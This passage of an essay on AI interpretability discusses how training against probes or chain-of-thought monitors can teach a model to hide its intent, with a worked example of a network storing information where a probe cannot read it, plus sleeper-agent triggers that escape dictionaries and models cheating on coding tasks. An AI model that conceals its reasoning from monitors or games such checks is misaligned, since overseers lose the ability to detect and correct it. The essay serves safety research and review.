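Even so, this case follows the procedure further than the chess study does. Other laboratories can compute the readable score from their own blood samples, without Pleiades, and test whether it works. The idea of looking at fragment length came from Pleiades, as did some of the cut-offs for what counts as short. Someone could have had the same idea from reading the cancer research, but looking inside Pleiades let Goodfire choose among many plausible signals before spending money on larger trials.

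### When asking the model is enough

AlphaZero, Evo 2 and Pleiades produce moves, DNA sequences and risk scores, not explanations. Researchers who want to learn from such models can study the outputs, vary the inputs or read the activations. Varying the inputs often takes less work than reading the activations. If Goodfire had suspected from the start that the diagnosis depended on fragment length, it could have altered the lengths in the data and checked whether the diagnosis changed. Reading the activations helps most when researchers have no hypothesis to test.

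People can also ask a language model what it has learned. Asking is enough to establish a mathematical theorem if the model writes the proof in a formal language and a checking program accepts every step. The theorem is then true however the model found it, so inspecting the model's internals could not make it more certain. People may still not understand why the theorem holds. They can ask for a simpler proof or a worked example, and it isn't clear that a list of the model's active features would help them more.

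Explanations have no such checker, but researchers can test whether an explanation helps people do something. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which language models put the unspoken skill of expert tutors into words. The researchers randomly assigned novice tutors different versions of this guidance, had each tutor respond to five students' mistakes, and assessed how useful and caring the responses were. The same design could have been used with the grandmasters if anyone had been able to write guidance for them.

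An explanation may not match the model's own computation, but this is less of a problem for people who want to learn about the world than for someone checking the model's safety, because they can accept any explanation that passes independent tests. Claude's schoolbook explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not describe what Claude had done, but a child could learn to add from it. The mismatch becomes a serious problem when the model's actual method is better than the one it describes, because the explanation then leaves out what people wanted to learn.

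Researchers can also combine the two approaches by reading one model and having another explain the result. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes work with the Mayo Clinic on small differences between people's genomes, many of which have unknown effects on health. The team trained probes to detect known biological functions in Evo 2's activations and measured how much each variant disturbed them. The accompanying dataset, *EVEE* (2026), contains about 4,900 such readings for each variant. A language model then wrote an explanation from the readings and standard information about the variant.

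On 154 well-documented variants, these explanations scored 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations based on the standard information alone. The language model evidently got information from inside Evo 2 that it could not work out by itself. But another language model assigned the scores, based on how well the explanations agreed with mechanisms that biologists had already established. Goodfire also points out that the probes can detect only the functions it trained them on, so they would miss a new mechanism. The company considers the explanations for variants of unknown effect to be hypotheses, which have not yet been tested in experiments.

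Asking a language model has a similar limitation. If a ministry asked one what agronomists have overlooked about wheat, the model could answer only with what it can put into words, and much of that would come from things agronomists have written. A network trained on the ministry's own records might have learned a pattern that appears in no text. Reading that network would take longer than asking a question, and most of what the analysts found would be already known or wrong, but they would be more likely to find the pattern there than by asking a model that had never processed the records.

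## Safety risks of training for readability and relying on it

If the agriculture ministry misreads its wheat network, the mistake does little harm, because agronomists test each rule in a field before anyone relies on it. People who read a model to decide whether it is safe often have no comparable test. If they wrongly conclude that it is harmless, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it. The risk is greater if developers trained the model to give good results on the tools these people use.

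### Rewarding a model for how it looks

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents displays of what leads an image classifier to its answer, such as a floppy-ear detector that contributes to the answer "Labrador retriever". Nearly all the techniques used in these displays are differentiable, so training can adjust the model's weights to change what the displays show. People could then give a model feedback on how it reached a decision as well as on the decision. This might correct faults that rarely show in the output, such as a subtle bias. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah compared this to asking students to show their work.

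The 2018 article warned that developers who did this would be optimising the model to look the way they wanted in the display, which might "lead to the model fooling us".

A small example shows how this can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose the ministry wants rules about wheat that hold anywhere in the country, so it doesn't want the network to rely on a farm's region. It trains a probe to detect the region in the activations and adds a penalty to the training objective:

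loss = prediction error + 0.5 × (probe's reading)²

| What the network does | Prediction error | Probe's reading | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the region, stored where the probe reads | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Uses soil measurements instead | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Uses the region, stored where the probe doesn't read | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The ministry wants the network that uses soil measurements, but the network that encodes the region where the probe can't detect it has the same loss, and the probe finds no sign of the region in either. If patchy soil records raised the soil-based network's error to 0.15, training would favour the network that hides the region.

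Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* makes the same point about a model that stores "cat" in one direction of its activations. If training penalises that direction, the model can store "cat" somewhere else. After training, the model can't move its concepts so easily, but it may still compensate for a blocked concept by using related ones that the probe missed.

A reading can also improve while the thing it stands for stays the same. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), researchers found features in a robot's control network that were associated with success, then used them to score candidate actions and picked the high scorers. These actions scored well above randomly chosen ones, but the robot did not succeed more often. The features were a poor guide to which action to choose, even though the researchers hadn't retrained the network and so it couldn't have learned to produce misleading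 scores.

### How much pressure each method creates

*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* distinguishes training for readability through the model's architecture from doing so through terms in the loss. The risk that a model will look more readable than it is depends largely on which method is used and on what the loss terms measure.

Constraints on structure create the least pressure toward misleading networks. Weight-sparse training zeroes all but the largest weights, regardless of what they do, and nobody scores how the result looks, so training doesn't reward a network for giving a false impression. It does reward packing more information into each remaining connection, which makes the network harder to read, but an analyst can see this by inspecting the network. The misleading circuits found in sparse models came from the pruning done after training. Some pressure returns if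 developers train many sparse models and keep the ones with the best readability scores.

A labelled-concept loss creates more, because it rewards particular variables for matching particular names. This was the objection in the forum post about Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. But the labels describe the text, so the right answer doesn't depend on what the model is doing, and a model can't lower the loss on "investing" by concealing an interest in investing. The main danger is concept leakage.

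The pressure is strongest when the loss penalises a monitor's verdict on the model itself, such as "this answer is deceptive". Developers rarely have an independent record of whether the model was deceiving anyone, so training rewards answers the monitor doesn't flag, whether the model has become honest or the monitor no longer detects its deception. A concept loss would have the same problem if a monitor supplied labels describing the model's conduct.

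The risk also depends on how the penalty reaches the model. If training works backwards through a probe, it computes how to change the activations to lower the probe's reading. In reinforcement learning, the probe usually supplies only a score, so the model has to come across a way of avoiding the probe before training can reinforce it. This seems safer, but one commenter on Neel Nanda's post about the subject guessed that it was worse, because a strategy found this way might defeat many probes instead of one.

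### The rule against training on internals

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the general objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned it into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output. They should never train on the method that produced the output, or on the results of the tools they use to inspect that method, because they need those tools to detect misbehavior.

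Mowshowitz was responding to work at OpenAI by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025). In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they had one language model read another's chain of thought for signs of cheating on programming tasks. This could catch far more cheating than monitoring the model's actions and outputs alone. They found that training against the monitor to suppress cheating may improve performance in the short run, but it leaves some misbehaviour in place and can teach a model to hide its intent. They recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning of leading models.

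Written reasoning differs from activations, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to activations. A model can stop writing about a plan and still follow it, and other tools might detect the plan in its activations. If the model learned to disguise its activations too, developers would have fewer ways to detect the plan.

Some people also disagree with where the rule draws the line. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) points out that developers already train language models on judgements of whether an answer looks good, which also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. John Wentworth objects to that practice for the same reason. Someone who accepts the practice needs a further argument for treating activations differently. The usual argument is that activations come earlier in the computation, so they can serve as a check on behaviour that training has already shaped.

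### Goodfire's case for intentional design

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) argues that developers should use interpretability during training. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, with little idea of what each example teaches. Goodfire wants to inspect what the model is about to learn from an example and let it learn only part of that, a process it calls intentional design.

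Its illustration is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. To see what a model would learn from this text, Goodfire computes a number for each feature in a sparse autoencoder:

effect on a feature = average over the text of z × (d · g)

Here z is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and g is the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the activations changed. Features for arithmetic and pirate speech score highly, but so do features for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So". Goodfire says that a developer who wants only the arithmetic can't get it by deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, because the data still rewards pirate speech and the model finds another way to produce it. It reports that other algorithms avoid this problem by "not fighting backprop", meaning that they don't work against the training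 signal from the data.

The company's main evidence concerns hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained some probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to detect doubtful claims, and others to assess whether a correction or retraction had worked. They used the second group's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model in training wrote the text, a frozen copy of the original model processed it, and the probes were applied only to the copy's activations. The model in training therefore could not raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. To mislead the probes, it would have to write text that misled the frozen copy.

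According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the full system made 58 per cent fewer false claims, with no decline on standard benchmarks. Training for 360 steps cost about $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps if the judge had been a language model that searches the web. The probes still worked on the trained model's own activations, so training had not destroyed the signal they detect.

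However, the model's own tendency to make fewer false claims accounts for only about 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the text as the model writes, which stops later claims from building on earlier errors, and the rest come from the corrected claims themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes alongside the finished model. Hallucination is also a favourable case, because a model that is unsure of a claim can always withdraw it. A model that scores higher by cheating has no equally easy honest alternative, so success with hallucinations is weak evidence of what such a model would learn.

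Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point". It also accepts that using interpretability in training may make it less reliable as an independent test, and suggests using one set of tools to train and another to test. Training needs tools that use little compute, while testers can use far more for a thorough examination before release. But if both sets assume that concepts lie along directions in the activations, a concept hidden from one might also be hidden from the other. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical.

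### The argument over who has to prove what

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimizes an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show which measures fail under optimization. Some goals may also be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model detecting that it is being watched.

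Nanda thinks training tends to take the easiest path. If the model can do well on a task only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. When there is another good way to do the task, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than that way is to learn. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes. A model that learns to avoid one fixed probe may still be readable with a new one, but a model that repeatedly learns to avoid new probes may end up with nothing that probes can read. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a final test, and says he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

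Critics in the comments worried less about the research than about how AI companies would use it. One expected companies to adopt any method that seemed to stop cheating unless someone had already shown that it caused concealment, and called this an inverted burden of proof. Another thought Goodfire, which had just raised $150 million, would have to sell its methods to the leading developers to justify its $1.25 billion valuation. Nanda found this unlikely, partly because a developer could reproduce the work on its own. He also expected the engineering to be too much trouble for companies to take on soon, though a commenter estimated it would take a few days.

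Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models, but argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that a different design could avoid the problem. In his account of the brain, people feel rewarded when they believe a distant friend is happy, so some mechanism must read their beliefs and turn them into a reward. The reward changes what they want, while their beliefs continue to change through prediction. The reward therefore does not directly train beliefs to evade that mechanism.

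Byrnes later added the caveat that if such a system happened to form a deceptive plan that the reader missed, the reward could still make it repeat the plan. His exception also doesn't help anyone training language models now, because they don't have separate stores for beliefs and desires.

Much of the disagreement would disappear if developers could show that training had left at least one reliable test unaffected. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends training on some signals and reserving others for testing, while noting that different monitors may have the same blind spots. This seems the best policy available, provided that before developers use a signal from inside a model to train a product, they show that the reserved tools still find faults planted by other researchers.

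### Keeping a signal out of training

Keeping a signal out of training is difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6.

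After such an accident, a company might measure the readability of the model's reasoning and find no change. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains how this measurement could miss a problem. A faulty grader affected 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood imagines that in a tiny fraction of these, the model wrote about a harmful goal and received a lower reward. The model could then learn to stop mentioning that goal but write about everything else as before, so its average readability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

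A test that isn't part of the reward can still influence training if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes. Olah saw interpretability as a second chance for developers, who could discard a model that had learned the wrong thing and train another. Ten failed reviews would give them only ten verdicts to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning may use a monitor's score millions of times, so reviews put much less pressure on the model. That pressure grows if developers use each detailed report to remove exactly what the reviewers found. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), compares the ideal check to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. The second scan is useful because a tumour doesn't shrink only on the part of the scan the doctor looks at, but a model trained to produce a clean scan might change only in the places that are checked.

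### What the unread part can contain

Harmful mechanisms will probably collect in the part of a model that nobody has read, so reading most of the model may not reveal most of them. Dictionaries capture common features better than rare ones, and missing a mechanism that matters only in unusual circumstances adds almost nothing to the average error. Training against a monitor may also have moved harmful mechanisms into the unread part.

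Most of a large model can remain unread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the features found would cover at most 3 per cent of the model's concepts.

Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, warned that such lists could give people a false sense of control. In a later review of that post, he gave the example of a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until its input contains a trigger. If analysts train a dictionary on text without the trigger, the features behind the bad behaviour never activate, so the dictionary has no entries for them, even if it reproduces ordinary activations almost perfectly. He also noted that publicity about sparse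 autoencoders had led to at least one policy memo that dismissed safety concerns by claiming that researchers had solved interpretability.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with the original post. He argued that developers can make AI safe by design only if they understand what happens inside neural networks, and that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough in advance. This is a good reason to continue the research. A partial reading is also very useful if a reviewer finds a harmful mechanism in the 3 per cent, but a reviewer who finds nothing there has learned very little about the other 97 per cent.

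### Accepting a plausible label

Reviewers can also misjudge the parts of a model they have read. They usually search the labels instead of examining each feature, so they will miss a harmful feature with a harmless label. If 95 per cent of Steerling-8B's 33,732 concept labels were right, almost 1,700 would still be wrong, and a search for harmful words would not show which ones.

Olah and colleagues noted that a label loses information even when it is roughly correct. Their image classifier had several floppy-ear detectors, which responded to slightly different degrees of droopiness, ear lengths and surroundings. They preferred examples to words, and wanted displays that do not lead people to infer more than the evidence supports. In a safety review, a feature labelled "persuasion" therefore needs examples from many contexts, because it might cover both advertising slogans and attempts to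 manipulate the user.

An alarming label can be wrong too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda mentioned a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself, but his team found that it was just very confused. A model can also represent something harmful without doing it. Charbel-Raphaël distinguishes between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. A model that warns people about fraud presumably needs some representation of fraud, so if a list of its features included nothing harmful, that would be a reason to distrust the list.

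Testing labels on new cases would catch many of these mistakes, but reviewers can't test the label of every feature in a large model. They have to choose which features to check, and the labels will influence that choice.

### Extracting hazardous knowledge

If people can read what a model knows about wheat, they may also be able to read what it knows about toxins or hacking. Companies mostly control such knowledge by training models to refuse certain requests and by filtering their answers. Neither measure stops someone who has the weights from reading the knowledge directly. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Goodfire hopes to extract ideas beyond current human understanding from Evo 2 and similar models. If this works, the same methods may also extract dangerous biological knowledge.

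A reader with bad intentions would face the same difficulties as the agronomists and would need laboratory tests to learn which extracted ideas were true. For now, people can usually get such knowledge more easily by running the model, as researchers did when they designed viruses with Evo 2. Better tools could change this, particularly for models that produce predictions rather than explanations.

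Reading a model's internal knowledge could also make it safer. Amodei argues that filters are hard to perfect because developers can't tell that a way around them exists until someone finds it, and that interpretability might show what dangerous knowledge a model has. Developers could then remove that knowledge or decide not to release the weights. But an audit that describes the knowledge in detail creates a second copy of it, and attackers can use named concepts as easily as developers can. Guide Labs can suppress a harmful concept in Steerling-8B while it runs, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the suppression. It therefore makes sense to decide who may see the knowledge extracted from a biological model before extracting it, and to publish the method separately from any hazardous results.

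### Faster progress in capabilities

Understanding why a model works can show developers how to make it more capable, which leaves less time to solve safety problems. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* reports that the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers, and that work on the internals of image models led to improved vision transformers. Goodfire expects intentional design to help align models and to help them learn from fewer examples. It says it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence, but a method that makes training more efficient would also help companies that are.

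According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah accepted in 2019 that his interpretability work would probably speed up AI progress. He thought the main question was whether deliberate design, based on understanding, could beat automated searches for better models. If it can't, interpretability will do little to accelerate AI but will still be useful for auditing. If it can, progress will speed up, but developers will also get used to understanding what they build. Olah compared this to bridge building. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen a bridge properly analysed, they would notice if the analysis were missing. He expected the benefit to outweigh the harm.

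Olah's bet is reasonable if the two effects do occur together. But a company could use a discovery about attention to build a faster model and never study the rest of the network, and competition would encourage it to. The examples so far are fairly modest, and they look more like this than like the change in habits Olah hoped for. Charbel-Raphaël once argued that the world was not coordinated enough for public interpretability research, but later judged that he had generally been wrong, since interpretability hadn't significantly boosted capabilities. He still would not be very surprised if it led to a far more data-efficient kind of AI. The case for Olah's bet is strongest for tools that test models and weakest for methods promoted mainly for making training cheaper.

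### What a reviewer can conclude from 88 per cent

Suppose a company wants to release a language model to answer customers' questions without supervision. Its developers give a reviewer a report on 10,000 randomly chosen conversations. The report attributes an average of 88 per cent of each prediction to the model's concepts, about the same share as in Steerling-8B, and no harmful concept appears among them.

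The reviewer should first check how much of the 88 per cent comes from labelled concepts. If half of it comes from unlabelled ones, the statement that no harmful concept appears covers only 44 per cent of the prediction. The other 12 per cent may also be enough to determine which of two close answers the model gives, such as a refusal or a dangerous instruction.

The 88 per cent figure also doesn't measure the chance that the review would notice a harmful mechanism. To estimate that chance, the company could use Olah's "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another has to find the change using only interpretability tools. If researchers planted 20 harmful behaviours in copies of the model and the method exposed 6, the estimate would be 30 per cent.

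If the review found no harmful behaviour, the reviewer can work out how common it could still be. If a mechanism is active in a share r of conversations and the review notices it with probability q each time, the chance of finding nothing in n conversations is (1 − qr)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3 ÷ (q × n), so higher rates are unlikely.

| Chance of noticing (q) | Highest likely rate | Cases per million conversations |
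|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 88%, if the reviewer mistakes coverage for detection | 0.034% | 340 |
| 30%, as measured on planted faults | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0%, if training has taught the model to avoid the concepts | No limit | No limit |

These figures assume that the 10,000 conversations resemble those the model will have after release, and that the review has an independent chance of detecting the mechanism each time. They don't cover triggers that never came up. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

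The reviewer can therefore report that in these conversations, the named concepts contributed a stated share of the predictions and none of their labels described anything harmful. This doesn't show that the model is safe or that it contains no dangerous knowledge. It could support a limited release in which staff check the answers, if ordinary tests of the model's behaviour also go well. Before approving unsupervised use, the reviewer should ask the developers to remove the unexplained 12 per cent on high-risk requests and see which answers change, and should have another team examine the model with tools that weren't used in training. The reviewer also needs the training records, because the clean report should be given almost no weight if the concept scores ever fed into a reward for appearing harmless.
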